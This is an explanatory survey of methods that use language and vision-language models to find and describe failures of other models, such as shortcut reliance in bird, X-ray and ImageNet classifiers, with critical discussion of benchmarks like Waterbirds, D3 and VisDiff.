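# Using language models and vision-language models to find and describe where other models fail

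## What an automated failure audit does and what it starts from

In an automated failure audit, one AI system searches for the conditions under which another fails and describes them in ordinary language. The searching system is a language model or a vision-language model, which also takes images as input. Its descriptions are then checked against data, because a language model can plausibly describe a failure that doesn't exist. Researchers have applied the method to image classifiers, text classifiers, chat models and image generators.

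A common test case is a classifier for bird photographs. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. Each bird is labeled waterbird or landbird. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear against water and 95% of the landbirds against land, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. A standard image network fitted the training images perfectly and had an average accuracy of 97.3% on test images, but its accuracy was 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background.

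The average conceals the weak group because of the weighting. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, and waterbirds on land make up just over 1% of that. A classifier could get every one of them wrong and lose about one point of average accuracy. An engineer who wants to fix the classifier needs something the average cannot give, a sentence such as:

> The classifier labels waterbirds as landbirds when the background is land, especially forest.

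The sentence states the class, the circumstance and the direction of the mistake. Readers can test it by running the classifier on photographs of ducks in the woods.

The model under audit, here the bird classifier, is the *subject model*. The system that writes the sentence is the *auditor*. The sentence is a *failure description*, a plain-language statement of the condition under which the subject model errs or behaves in an unwanted way. The inputs that satisfy a description form its *slice*. The basic measurement on a slice is the *error-rate gap*, the subject model's error rate inside the slice minus its error rate outside. The gap for the worst group in Waterbirds is about 37 percentage points, if we use the overall error rate of 2.7% to approximate the rate outside.

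The failure comes from a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not make the label correct. Guessing the label from the background alone would be right for 95% of the training images, but the background does not determine a bird's species. Shortcuts also occur in data where nobody added them deliberately. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) cites models for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays whose predictions depended on the presence of a chest drain, a device that doctors typically use to treat the condition. Such models often err on patients without a drain, for whom a missed diagnosis could be life-threatening.

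### The parts of an auditor

Most auditors of image models rely on two ready-made tools, a captioner and CLIP. A captioner writes a short sentence about the content of each image, so a program can search the captions for recurring words. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one network for images and one for texts. Both convert their input into a list of numbers, which is a point in a shared space. Training on images paired with their captions moved matching pairs close together, so the closeness of two points serves as a score for how well a text fits an image. CLIP can therefore rank thousands of photographs by their fit to "a bird in a forest" even if nobody has labelled the backgrounds.

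Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, used both tools on a Waterbirds classifier. They captioned the images that the classifier got wrong, extracted the common keywords, and scored each keyword *a* within a class as

score(*a*) = average similarity of *a* to the misclassified images − average similarity of *a* to the correctly classified images.

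For the waterbird class, "bamboo forest" scored 3.61 and "forest" 2.27. "Bird" scored −0.09, as expected for a word that fits both sets equally well. The subtraction matters because "bird" is bound to be common in captions of misclassified birds, so a plain word count would rank it high. The output is still a list of words, so someone has to turn "bamboo forest" into a claim about the classifier, and Kim and colleagues leave the final judgement to the user. They also warn that a captioner trained on web images may write uninformative captions for medical or satellite pictures.

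Auditors that write whole sentences usually have two components. The *proposer* writes candidate descriptions from examples, and the *verifier* decides whether a description applies to each example, so that someone can count how often it holds. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, split the work this way because the prompt for their proposer, GPT-3, had room for only five texts from each of the two sets under comparison, and a pattern in ten texts may be due to chance. They therefore used a question-answering model as the verifier to test every candidate on 400 random pairs, and ranked the candidates by how well they held up. Prompts can now be longer, but a separate count is still needed because a description that a model wrote from some examples may not hold for the others.

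An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or compares outputs in place of a human. It is needed when the subject model gives free-form answers and there is no answer key. The judge can act as the verifier and decide whether a description fits an example, in which case its mistakes put the wrong examples into the slice. It can also decide whether the subject model's answer was wrong, and if it marks good answers as bad, the audit counts failures that never happened. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) calls the unreliability of LLM judges a critical concern when differences are subtle and false positives have serious consequences.

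### What people did before

The oldest method is to read the errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues call manual inspection time-consuming and open to confirmation bias, and Hua, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Discover, Explain, Improve*, find it limited in both efficiency and quality. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (2026) still uses manual inspection, and identifies twelve failure modes in wrong answers from three vision-language models, including miscounting, misreading text in the image, and attaching a colour to the wrong object. Such broad categories help to sort errors but give little idea of which images a particular model will miscount.

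Another approach is to write tests in advance, as software engineers do. CheckList, which Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) presented in *Beyond Accuracy*, gives the tester a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation or recognising names. The columns are kinds of test: simple cases with a known answer, changes to the input that should not affect the output (swapping one city for another in a complaint about an airline), and changes that should push the output in a known direction. Templates turn one test idea into many sentences. On simple negated sentences such as "I didn't love the food", a commercial sentiment model failed 76.4% of the time. In a user study, participants with CheckList found almost three times as many bugs as those without it. But testers only cover the capabilities they think of, and Ribeiro and colleagues concede that writing tests from scratch takes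 considerable creativity and often leaves low coverage.

Clustering makes the audit depend less on what the tester can imagine. Domino, by Eyuboglu and colleagues, embeds every image with CLIP and fits a statistical model that groups images by their embedding, true label and the subject model's prediction. Images that look alike and that the subject model gets wrong in the same way tend to end up in the same cluster. A person then usually looks at each cluster and names it.

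In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) measured how well people can describe where a model fails. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images on which an object detector had done badly, and asked them to describe the group of images where it underperforms. They then gathered new images matching each description, and counted the description as correct if the detector's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that type of object. When the original images were drawn at random from the detector's errors, 35% of the descriptions were correct. This rose to 49% with clusters of images found by PlaneSpot and 73% with clusters found by Domino, though only Domino's improvement over the random draw was statistically significant.

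In the same study, all three people who saw the same cluster agreed on its meaning in only 25% of cases. Descriptions that fit the displayed images well were also no more likely to be correct. Of those that matched at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% overall. Johnson and colleagues suspect that the way the images are selected explains this. A clustering method that favours errors can fill a grid with failures on, say, snowy scenes even when the detector handles most snowy scenes well. The study is small and covers one detector on everyday photographs, but the selection problem also applies to later methods, because a language model that receives the same 20 images cannot tell from them how the detector does on the rest.

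### Three demands on a description

A failure description should be precise, meaning true of the failures and false of the successes. In Waterbirds, "the classifier fails on pictures of birds" is true of every failure, but it is equally true of the successes. "The classifier fails on forest backgrounds" is more specific but still wrong, because the training data taught the classifier to recognise landbirds in forests. The description has to mention the waterbird and the land together. Frequency is separate from accuracy, since a description can be perfectly accurate and apply to only one prompt in a thousand. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), which describes differences between two language models, measures both. It has an LLM judge check each description on fresh pairs of responses, and records how often the described behaviour appears and, when it does, how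 often the description attributes it to the right model.

It should also be novel, meaning that the people responsible for the model did not already know it. Domino can name its clusters without a human, and in about 35% of test settings its top choice was the exact name of the slice or a synonym, but it picks each name from a prepared list of phrases. The explanations in the benchmark of Hua and colleagues also come from a list, of 38 features of text such as sentence length and negation. Neither approach can name a failure that is missing from its list. Asking a language model to write the list does not solve this problem. In one prompt, *GH-ESD* (2025) asks for every possible reason why a vision model might fail, given only a description of the task. The answers will tend to be sensible, so an experienced engineer may have thought of most of them already. Kim and colleagues got further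 by working from captions of actual errors. In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they found that a classifier tended to mistake ants for bees when the picture contained a flower.

Finally, a description should be verifiable. Two people given the same description and the same new images should sort the images the same way, and there must be enough suitable images for a test. "Waterbird in front of bamboo" is specific enough for people to agree on, whereas each reader will interpret "visually confusing scene" differently. Finding enough images can be harder than getting people to agree. Johnson and colleagues had to leave 44 of their 180 descriptions out of the accuracy test because they could not find 15 matching images for each. Even with enough images, a statistical test is needed to rule out chance as the cause of a difference in error rates.

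These demands conflict. Adding conditions to a description can make it more precise, but each condition shrinks the slice and leaves fewer examples to test it on. Broad, familiar categories are the easiest to verify, because labels for them exist and people agree on what they mean, but they are also the least likely to be new discoveries. To score an auditor automatically, researchers usually need failures they already know how to describe correctly, so the scores mostly measure how well it rediscovers known failures. The demand for novelty is hardest to meet in goal misgeneralization, where a model keeps its skills in new situations but pursues an unintended goal that nobody may have thought to look for.

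### Three starting points

The procedure an auditor can follow depends on what it starts with. The most convenient starting point is a set of known errors, meaning cases in a labelled dataset where the subject model's prediction disagrees with the label. Kim and colleagues start from such a set, as do the clustering methods. These are real mistakes, but someone has to label the data, and the set can include only errors on cases the data contain. Sagawa and colleagues could balance their test set because they had made the images. In 1,000 test images with the same skew as the training set, about 12 would show a waterbird on land, and at an error rate of 40% an auditor would have about five mistakes to learn from.

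The auditor may instead have two sets to compare, with no errors marked in either. Zhong and colleagues define the task as finding a sentence that is true more often of one set than of the other. When the sets are the two classes of a training dataset, that sentence can expose a shortcut before anyone has collected errors. Their system reported that words like "not" and "never" are associated with one of the labels in a well-known dataset of contradictory and compatible sentence pairs. The sets can also be two language models' answers to the same prompts. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* compares such answers to find what else changed when developers altered a model, and builds its candidate descriptions from the answers instead of a list fixed beforehand. Someone still has to decide whether a difference is unwanted before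 it counts as a failure.

Sometimes the auditor can only query the subject model, so it must produce its own evidence. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026), a questioner model asks the subject model questions about images, a verifier model checks the answers, and the questioner learns by trial and error to ask questions that cause mistakes. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes a system that writes down which visual features an image model seems to depend on, then tests that hypothesis on new cases. Such auditors can find failures that no existing dataset contains. However, they often lack reference answers and need another model to judge the subject model's responses, so the judge's mistakes can be reported as failures of the subject model.

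Developers can combine these sources of evidence. *VisionPsy-Nano* (2026) did this for a small vision-language model designed for personal devices. It first ran the model on the whole pool of training questions and kept the clear errors. A stronger model then looked for weaknesses outside that pool, starting from a handful of hypotheses. Over successive rounds, the stronger model rewrote all of the initial hypotheses and found failures in categories that none of them covered, including refusals and gibberish arithmetic.

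## Turning a set of known errors into descriptions

Once a dataset has labels, a program can list the subject model's errors in seconds. It is harder to find what the errors have in common, describe it in words, and decide which other images fit the description. Some auditors produce keywords or combinations of tags, and more recent ones write whole sentences.

### Keywords from captions

Bias-to-Text (B2T), the keyword method of Kim and colleagues, works on one class at a time, using a validation set (labelled data held back from training). A standard extractor picks up to 20 words or short phrases from the captions of the misclassified images. CLIP then scores each one by its average cosine similarity to those images minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones. This difference cannot exceed 2, but some published scores reach 7, so the reported values are presumably multiplied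 by 100.

One test case is a classifier that separates blond hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. For the blond class, "man" scored 1.06 and "actress" scored −1.63, so the errors look like men and the successes look like actresses. Kim and colleagues give a fuller list, in which "man" scores 1.22 instead of 1.06. They also report that accuracy was 38.2% on the "man" subgroup, compared with 86.0% on blond people overall.

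The score does not measure how severe a failure is. In the same list, "player" scores only 0.42, but accuracy on its subgroup is 27.8%, lower than for "man". Kim and colleagues defend the score by reporting a correlation of −0.95 with subgroup accuracy across the keywords for waterbirds. But they computed that accuracy using a ranking of images by CLIP similarity to the keyword. The score uses the same similarities, so a strong correlation was almost guaranteed.

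B2T produced its less expected findings on two larger collections, ImageNet and Dollar Street. Dollar Street contains photographs of household objects from countries with very different incomes.

| Dataset | Class | Keyword | Score | Accuracy on the class | Accuracy on the keyword's subgroup |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet | ant | flower | 1.03 | 30.0% | 20.9% |
| ImageNet | horizontal bar | playground | 5.09 | 70.8% | 9.5% |
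| ImageNet | stethoscope | baby | 1.23 | 69.1% | 24.4% |
| Dollar Street | wardrobe | cave | 1.83 | 60.7% | 0.0% |
| Dollar Street | stove | fire | 0.80 | 50.0% | 0.0% |

The classifier mistook horizontal bars in playgrounds for swings and stethoscopes near babies for pacifiers. Some keywords revealed wrong labels rather than wrong predictions. For example, "bee" came up for images labelled "fly" because the insects were bees.

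"Cave" needs more interpretation. It comes from captions such as "the cave is full of surprises", which the captioner generated for a wardrobe in Tanzania. Kim and colleagues explain that wardrobes in low-income countries are often in dark, cave-like places. The description is literally wrong, but it led them to a real weakness on objects from poorer homes. The zeros in the last column are probably based on very few photographs, since "room" and "sink" also have an accuracy of zero for stoves despite their negative scores.

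The ImageNet results have a different weakness. The subject model was CLIP used as a classifier, the captioner was built on CLIP, and the scorer was another version of CLIP, so all three may misinterpret the same scenes.

These results come from an earlier generation of captioners. Kim and colleagues compared five captioners released between 2021 and 2023. All five yielded "man", "forest" and "beach", but only one yielded "rainforest" or "lake". The choice of captioner therefore affected the finer detail but not the main biases found.

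### Combinations of tags

A keyword names one circumstance, but some failures need several at once. Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023), in *PRIME*, start with a tagging model that lists the objects, actions and colours in every image, whether or not the classifier got it right. They discard rare tags, which leaves about 100 per class, and then try every combination of up to four. A combination counts as a failure mode if it meets three conditions:

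- Enough images carry all of its tags (30 in one run).
- The classifier's accuracy on those images is well below its accuracy on the class (30 percentage points in the same run).
- No tag is redundant. Removing any one of them must raise accuracy by at least 10 points for a pair, 5 for a set of three and 2.5 for a set of four.

That run covered 88,400 images of 17 kinds of animal and found 132 failure modes in under five minutes. One of them combined three tags that describe a black ape hanging from a branch. Accuracy was 86.23% on all ape images but 41.88% on those with all three tags. On new images, accuracy was 41.18% with all three tags, about 55% with any two, and about 70% when only one was required. Testing one tag at a time would have revealed three mild problems but not the severe drop in accuracy when the tags occur together.

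With 100 tags there are about 4.1 million combinations of up to four, so the model will appear to do badly on some of them by chance. The minimum group size and the check on new images help reduce this risk, but every method here raises the question of how much proof a candidate needs.

Rezaei and colleagues also give a reason to distrust clusters. In CelebA, two images that shared at least five attributes were 34% of the time farther apart in CLIP's space than a random pair. A cluster of neighbouring images can therefore mix several attributes and leave out images that belong in it.

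Tags can also be ambiguous, because they aren't linked to particular objects in the image. One failure mode for foxes combines a zoo with the tag "white", and accuracy on it is 35.29%, compared with 81.96% for all foxes. But "white" may describe the fox or something behind it. Rezaei and colleagues therefore report the bare tags, and use a language model to turn them into sentences only when making test images.

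HiBug2 (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) also searches through tag combinations. According to *GH-ESD*, it uses a vision-language model to tag each object separately, which gives more detail than tagging the whole picture. It still cannot easily express how two objects relate.

### Hypotheses from a language model

Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024) built an artificial dataset for *LADDER* that shows how tags can miss relations between objects. Images of one class always have a yellow box to the left of a red box, while in the other class the boxes are placed at random. The tags "yellow box" and "red box" fit both classes equally well, but a sentence can include the word "left". LADDER, which gives sentences to a language model, identified the classifier's reliance on position.

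It selects the sentences by comparing successes with errors. A classifier converts each image into a list of numbers before it decides on a label. Ghosh and colleagues fit a linear map from those numbers into CLIP's space, so that every image becomes a point there, placed according to how the classifier represents it. For one class they then compute

Δ = average point of the correctly classified images − average point of the misclassified images.

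Δ points towards whatever the successes have and the errors lack. The program embeds each sentence in a collection and ranks the sentences by their dot product with Δ. It keeps the top 200 for everyday photographs and the top 100 for medical images. For waterbirds, the list included sentences about a seagull on a dock and a duck in the ocean.

The sentences can describe images other than the ones under study. Ghosh and colleagues used captions of the validation images for everyday photographs, but for chest X-rays they used radiology reports from a separate collection. This makes the method usable where captioners perform poorly, as long as text about similar images exists.

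The language model, GPT-4o in the main experiments, receives the sentences and an explanation that they describe features present in the successes and missing from the errors. It returns a list of hypotheses, each naming an attribute the classifier may be biased towards, with five test sentences for each hypothesis. It receives no images, and the prompt avoids words such as "water", "gender" and "tube", which would reveal the answer.

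To test a hypothesis, the program averages the CLIP embeddings of its five sentences. It takes the dot product of that average with each image's embedding and treats images that score below a threshold as lacking the attribute. If the error rate among those images is at least 10% above the rate for the whole class, they form an error slice. The description therefore names what the images lack, such as water in the waterbird images the classifier gets wrong. B2T would describe the same failure by naming the forest that is present.

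Ghosh and colleagues tested LADDER on six datasets. Waterbirds, CelebA and MetaShift contain everyday photographs. MetaShift shows cats and dogs, and the cats tend to appear indoors. The other three datasets are one set of chest X-rays and two of mammograms. LADDER found the known shortcut in each dataset. In the X-rays, the shortcut was the chest tube. The classifier was about 98% accurate on patients with a collapsed lung who had a tube, and 31% accurate on those who didn't. LADDER also proposed finer medical categories, such as particular types of calcification in the breast.

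The classifier clearly relies on the shortcut, but the gap between 98% and 31% probably overstates its effect. Ghosh and colleagues use the classifier's own representation of an image to decide whether it shows a tube. Failing to recognise a collapsed lung can therefore also push the image away from the sentences about tubes and into the "without" group. Elsewhere they report that an ordinarily trained classifier has an accuracy of 60.3% on patients annotated as having no tube. This figure and the 31% may come from different settings, but the one based on annotations is the safer guide to the size of the failure.

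They avoided this problem by giving the language model a table of patient and scanner data instead of sentences. The model suggested age as a factor, and the recorded ages then showed a gap of 19.5 percentage points between patients over 70 and the rest. Age came from the records, so it didn't have to be inferred from an embedding.

The usual summary score for such methods is Precision@10. For each known slice, it takes the best-matching discovered slice and measures what fraction of its ten top-ranked images belong to the known one. Ghosh and colleagues report that LADDER beat Domino and FACTS, another clustering method, with an improvement of about 50% on medical images. In the *GH-ESD* comparison, LADDER scored below both on everyday photographs, with 0.86 against 1.00 on Waterbirds and 0.85 against 0.90 on CelebA. Waterbirds has two known slices, so a difference of 0.14 is about three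 images out of twenty. These benchmarks are too easy to show which method is better, and the medical results are stronger evidence for LADDER.

### Failures of individual objects

All of these methods treat a model's output on an image as either right or wrong. But an object detector draws a box around each object it finds, so it can find nine cars in a street and miss the tenth. If the auditor marks the whole image as an error, the nine correct detections are grouped with the missed one, which makes it harder to identify what went wrong. *GH-ESD*, published in December 2025, describes a method that judges each object, or each mistaken box, separately.

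The program gets its hypotheses from two sources. First, a language model lists possible reasons for failure from the task description alone. Second, a vision-language model describes regions in a sample of images, and a language model picks out recurring attributes and their values, such as "occluded by a person" or "occluded by a car", and rewrites them as short phrases. Neither source requires a list of errors, which the program uses only to check the hypotheses.

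For that check, a vision-language model looks at each region and answers whether it matches the hypothesis. The program reads the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", *z*(yes) and *z*(no), and converts them into a matching score between 0 and 1:

*c* = exp(*z*(yes)) / [exp(*z*(yes)) + exp(*z*(no))]

GH-ESD checks whether objects that match a hypothesis more strongly fail more often, as they should if the hypothesis is true. One could instead use the match scores to form a group and keep the hypothesis if the group's error rate was above a threshold. But that threshold is hard to choose because error rates vary from one kind of failure to another. A group may also have a high error rate because the vision-language model put the wrong objects in it.

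The program keeps objects with a score above 0.5 and sorts them by score. It then slides a window along the sorted list and fits a line to errors against scores inside each window. The hypothesis passes if the steepest line has a slope above 0.2. "Dumpsters that look like a truck" passed, while "very distant cars" failed because the error rate did not rise consistently with the score.

This check is loose, because one steep window is enough even if the trend is flat elsewhere, and a window may contain as few as five objects. It can also miss a real failure when the attribute is either fully present or absent. If every closed umbrella gets a score near 1, the scores don't vary enough for errors to rise with them, however many closed umbrellas the detector misses. A plain comparison of error rates would catch that case.

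The trend check beat the threshold by an average of 3.7% in F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. A stricter version that uses rank correlation and requires statistical significance did about as well as the original (0.78 against 0.77). The trend is useful alongside the error-rate gap, but these results are too close to justify dropping the gap.

The main test used a new benchmark of about 12,000 images. Three computer vision researchers studied the errors of several models and defined 21 slices for object detection, and annotators marked which objects belonged to each. About three quarters of GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses matched a known slice (a precision of 0.74), and together they covered about 19 of the 21 slices (a recall of 0.90). HiBug2 produced 3,666 tag combinations, with a precision of 0.36 and a recall of 0.71.

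The difference in volume matters as much as the scores, since a person can read 102 sentences in an afternoon. The results also fit the limits of tags, since "bicycle" and "occluded" don't show which object blocks the other, as "bicycle partially occluded by a person" does. The two methods were closer on Precision@10, at 0.73 and 0.63, and almost level on Precision@5.

There are two reasons to treat the 0.74 with caution. First, Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the hypotheses and judged whether they matched the known slices. Second, the benchmark's creators replaced the detectors' errors outside the 21 slices with correct answers. This removed stray errors that could have made a false hypothesis look true, but also any real failures the creators had overlooked. The result therefore shows that GH-ESD can recover failures that three experts had identified, but not whether it can find others.

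Hypotheses written from general knowledge alone reached a Precision@10 of 0.62, while those drawn from the data alone reached 0.21. This gap is discouraging for finding novel failures, because most of the benchmark's failures were apparently of a kind that a language model could guess without seeing the data.

### Choosing a procedure

Keywords are enough when a person will study the results and the likely problem is a single background or object. They also take little computation. B2T captioned 19,867 portraits in about half an hour on one graphics card and scored the keywords in under a minute. Tag combinations suit large datasets and failures that involve several factors, and anyone can repeat the search exactly. Full sentences are better when position, interaction or resemblance may matter, or when readers need a claim they can test directly.

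An auditor can write captions once and search them many times, but a caption written before anyone had a hypothesis may omit the detail that the hypothesis concerns. A vision-language model can check the images for that detail directly. *GH-ESD* compares ways of matching images to hypotheses on NICO++, a collection of everyday subjects in varied settings. Matching by embeddings, as CLIP does, gave a Precision@10 of 0.51 and took a tenth of a second per 1,000 images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small vision-language model, reached 0.69 in ten seconds per 1,000 images, and GPT-4o reached 0.71 in five minutes. At those speeds, checking 102 hypotheses against 12,000 images would take about three and a half hours with the small model and over four days with GPT-4o.

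In the same tests, scores stayed between 0.67 and 0.69 whichever language model wrote the hypotheses. An auditor with a limited budget is therefore better off spending it on the verifier before the proposer. The models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so the absolute scores and speeds are out of date, as are LADDER's results with GPT-4o.

None of the methods has a fixed minimum number of errors, but their settings give an idea of how many are needed. Waterbirds has 1,199 validation images, and at the classifier's error rates B2T would have had between about 120 and 290 errors to caption across both classes. PRIME needs much more data because each added tag shrinks the group. If three tags each appear in a fifth of a class's images and are independent, all three occur together in 0.8% of them, so a group of 30 requires 3,750 images.

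GH-ESD can propose a failure without seeing any errors, but it needs examples to confirm one. The smallest detection slice in its benchmark consists of 12 open suitcases that the detectors missed. Eight of the ten top-ranked objects for the matching hypothesis belonged to this slice. There were too few examples of cars severely hidden by trees to confirm or rule out a failure.

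## Describing how two sets of texts or images differ

B2T and LADDER both find failures by comparing a classifier's errors with its successes. A sentence that is true more often of the errors describes a failure. The same comparison works for any two sets of examples. For instance, if a sentence is true more often of deployment data than of training data, it describes something the model has had little chance to learn. A system that describes how two sets differ can therefore carry out many kinds of audit, depending on which sets the user gives it.

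### The objective

Zhong and colleagues turned the task into a search problem in 2022, with a system that later papers call D3. For a description such as "is more positive", they define *h*(*a*, *b*) as 1 if people would say the description fits text *a* better than text *b*, and 0 otherwise. The system looks for the description with the highest "classification accuracy":

CA(*h*) = average of *h*(*a*, *b*) over random pairs, with *a* from A and *b* from B.

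Suppose someone draws one text from each set and guesses that the better-fitting one came from A. CA is how often the guess is right.

Asking people about every pair would cost too much, so D3's verifier answers instead. It gets each question twice, with the texts swapped the second time:

estimate of *h*(*a*, *b*) = ½ [*V*(*a*, *b*) − *V*(*b*, *a*) + 1],

where *V* is 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". A verifier that says "yes" both times contributes a half, so a tendency to agree doesn't inflate the score. A useless description gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1.

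For a yes-or-no property that holds for a fraction *p* of A and *q* of B, CA = ½ (1 + *p* − *q*). The best description is therefore the one with the largest *p* − *q*, which may not have the largest error-rate gap. Take a classifier that is wrong on 10% of its inputs. A description that fits 30% of the errors and 10% of the successes has a *p* − *q* of 0.20, and the error rate is 25% inside its slice and 8% outside. Another description fits only 2% of the errors and 0.1% of the successes. Its *p* − *q* is 0.019, but the error rate inside its slice is 69%. The first description scores much higher, so an auditor looking for rare but severe failures needs to compute the error-rate gap as well.

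The proposer's prompt fits five texts from each set, and when the sets overlap, those texts may not show the difference. Zhong and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to tell the sets apart. They filled some prompts with the texts the classifier was most confident about and others with texts from the whole set, which produced 60 candidate descriptions. They also cut off each answer at the first comma or full stop, so the verifier had only one claim to check.

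D3 was tested on 54 text classification tasks for which people had described the positive class. A 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 on its own produced a close match to the human description among its top five in 7% of tasks. Ranking the candidates with the verifier raised this to 31%, training the proposer on example hypotheses raised it to 61%, and using a larger GPT-3 raised it to 76%.

In one case D3's description was better than the human one. Researchers had been using a dataset called SUBJ to test whether models can separate subjective from objective sentences. D3 described the "objective" class as plot summaries of films and the "subjective" class as quotes from film reviews. Zhong and colleagues checked the original paper and confirmed that SUBJ's creators had collected the sentences that way.

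D3 also reported that the spam messages in another dataset contained more hyperlinks. To test whether this affected a classifier trained on that data, Zhong and colleagues gave it ten of their own work messages containing links. It labelled all ten as spam, but none after they removed the links. This test is much stronger evidence that the classifier relied on links than the difference between the sets, which shows only that the shortcut was available.

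### Adding the user's goal

Two large sets usually differ in many ways, most of them useless to the person asking. In *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2023) gave the proposer a statement of what the user wants to know, such as how the side effects of two drugs compare. They call the task D5 and judge each description by two criteria.

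The first is validity:

*V*(*h*) = average of *T*(*h*, *x*) over A − average of *T*(*h*, *x*) over B,

where *T*(*h*, *x*) runs from 0 to 1 and measures how certain readers are that description *h* is true of text *x*. For clear yes-or-no properties this is again *p* − *q*. The second criterion is relevance to the goal, which raters score as 0, 1 or 2. Suppose a teacher compares high-scoring essays with low-scoring ones to learn about writing style. The description "achieves higher scores" has perfect validity and no relevance.

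Zhong and colleagues built two collections to measure the effect of supplying the goal. SynD5 has 300 artificial problems with known answers. In each problem, the two sets of texts differ in two ways, only one of which is relevant to the goal. For example, one set might be entirely in English and mostly about sport, and the other entirely in French and mostly about art, when the user has asked about topic. With GPT-4 as the proposer and a language model checking the candidates, accuracy rose from 15% without the goal to 27% with it. The paper says the system was correct "12% more often", but the gain is 12 percentage points, or a relative increase of 80%. Supplying the goal mainly helps the system report the relevant difference, since reporting the difference in language would also describe the sets correctly.

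OpenD5 contains 675 real problems with no known answers, on subjects from airline reviews to the errors of language models. On a sample of 100, three of the researchers rated candidates without knowing which prompts had included the goal. The paper reports relevant candidates "31% more often" with the goal, a relative increase. With the goal, 88% of candidates scored above zero for relevance, compared with 68% without it. Average relevance rose from 1.20 to 1.68 in the researchers' ratings, but only from 1.44 to 1.56 in crowdworkers' ratings.

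The researchers also rated novelty, meaning how hard it would be to think of the description in five minutes without seeing the data. The average rose from 0.97 to 1.24 out of 2 when the proposer was given a goal. This is encouraging for audits, because a goal could easily have pushed the proposer towards obvious answers.

Checking the candidates mattered even more than the goal. On SynD5, GPT-4 with the goal but no check was right only 8% of the time. But the check is imperfect. Zhong and colleagues confirmed 13 of D5's findings with human readers, and for all 13 the human estimate of validity was lower than the automatic one, usually by half or more. Some drop was likely, because they had picked findings that looked strong enough to pass.

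One of the 13 concerned a failure of GPT-3 Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, on statements that undermine a claim. Positive or uplifting language was more common in the statements that Curie misjudged and another model got right. Curie may have equated "undermining" with negative tone. Human readers put the validity of this description at 0.12, half the automatic estimate.

### From texts to images

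*Describing Differences in Image Sets with Natural Language* (Dunlap, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adapted the approach to images in a system called VisDiff. In each round, VisDiff samples 20 images from each set and captions them with BLIP-2, an early vision-language model. GPT-4 then reads the captions and proposes ten differences. After three rounds, each with fresh samples, CLIP scores every image in both sets against all 30 candidates.

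VisDiff ranks the candidates by *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here, AUROC is the probability that a random image from A scores higher than a random image from B, with ties counting as half. Suppose three images from A have CLIP scores of 0.31, 0.28 and 0.24 for a description, and three from B have 0.26, 0.22 and 0.20. The A image scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, all except 0.24 against 0.26, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. D3 has the same objective, but in VisDiff CLIP scores determine which member of a pair fits the description better. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which helps when comparing descriptions because CLIP scores tend to be higher for some phrases than for others.

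To test VisDiff, Dunlap and colleagues built VisDiffBench, which has 187 pairs of image sets with known differences. VisDiff's often-quoted accuracies of 61% for the top description and 80% for the top five apply only to the 50 hardest pairs.

| Part of VisDiffBench | Pairs | Example of A and B | Top description correct | Correct answer in top five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 50 | Dogs or cats playing in a park | 88% | 99% |
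| Medium | 50 | SUVs or sedans on a road | 75% | 86% |
| Hard | 50 | People doing yoga or meditating in the mountains | 61% | 80% |
| Changes of style or setting | 37 | Sketches or ordinary photographs | 78% | 96% |

Weighted by the number of pairs, the averages are about 75% and 90%. They include half credit for answers that GPT-4 judged to be partial matches. GPT-4 also wrote the 150 pairs of phrases behind the first three rows and proposed the answers, so the benchmark may favour differences that are easy for GPT-4 to propose.

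CLIP was the best of three verifiers on the hard pairs. When LLaVA-1.5, a vision-language model, answered yes or no for each image, the top description was right only 38% of the time. Dunlap and colleagues attribute CLIP's advantage to its graded scores. This may explain the different result in *GH-ESD*, which uses graded matches and found that a small vision-language model beat embeddings. CLIP also needs less compute, because it processes each image once however many candidates there are.

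In one application, Dunlap and colleagues compared two ImageNet classifiers with similar overall accuracy, CLIP (72%) and a standard network, ResNet-50 (75%). Set A held the images that only CLIP got right, and set B held the rest. One of the top descriptions of how A differed from B was "brands and specific product labeling". CLIP recognised 96% of tobacco shops, while ResNet-50 recognised only half, and the main difference between the sets for that class was a sign hanging from the building. This fits earlier evidence that CLIP relies on text in images and can mistake an apple labelled "iPod" for an iPod.

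They also compared the images that two ResNet models misclassified with those they classified correctly. The two highest-ranked descriptions of the errors were "humanized object items" and "people interacting with objects". They then used an object detector to find the images with people, and kept only classes with roughly equal numbers of images with and without people, since people might otherwise appear more often in classes that are hard for other reasons. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower on images with people for one model and 3.6 points lower for the other. The models did do worse on these images, but only slightly, even though the descriptions ranked highest.

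*ImageSet2Text* (2025) replaces the proposer's separate captions with a graph that summarises each whole set. This gave better descriptions in five of six cases where VisDiff had failed, but a test on only VisDiff's failures cannot show which method is better overall.

### Doing without the language model

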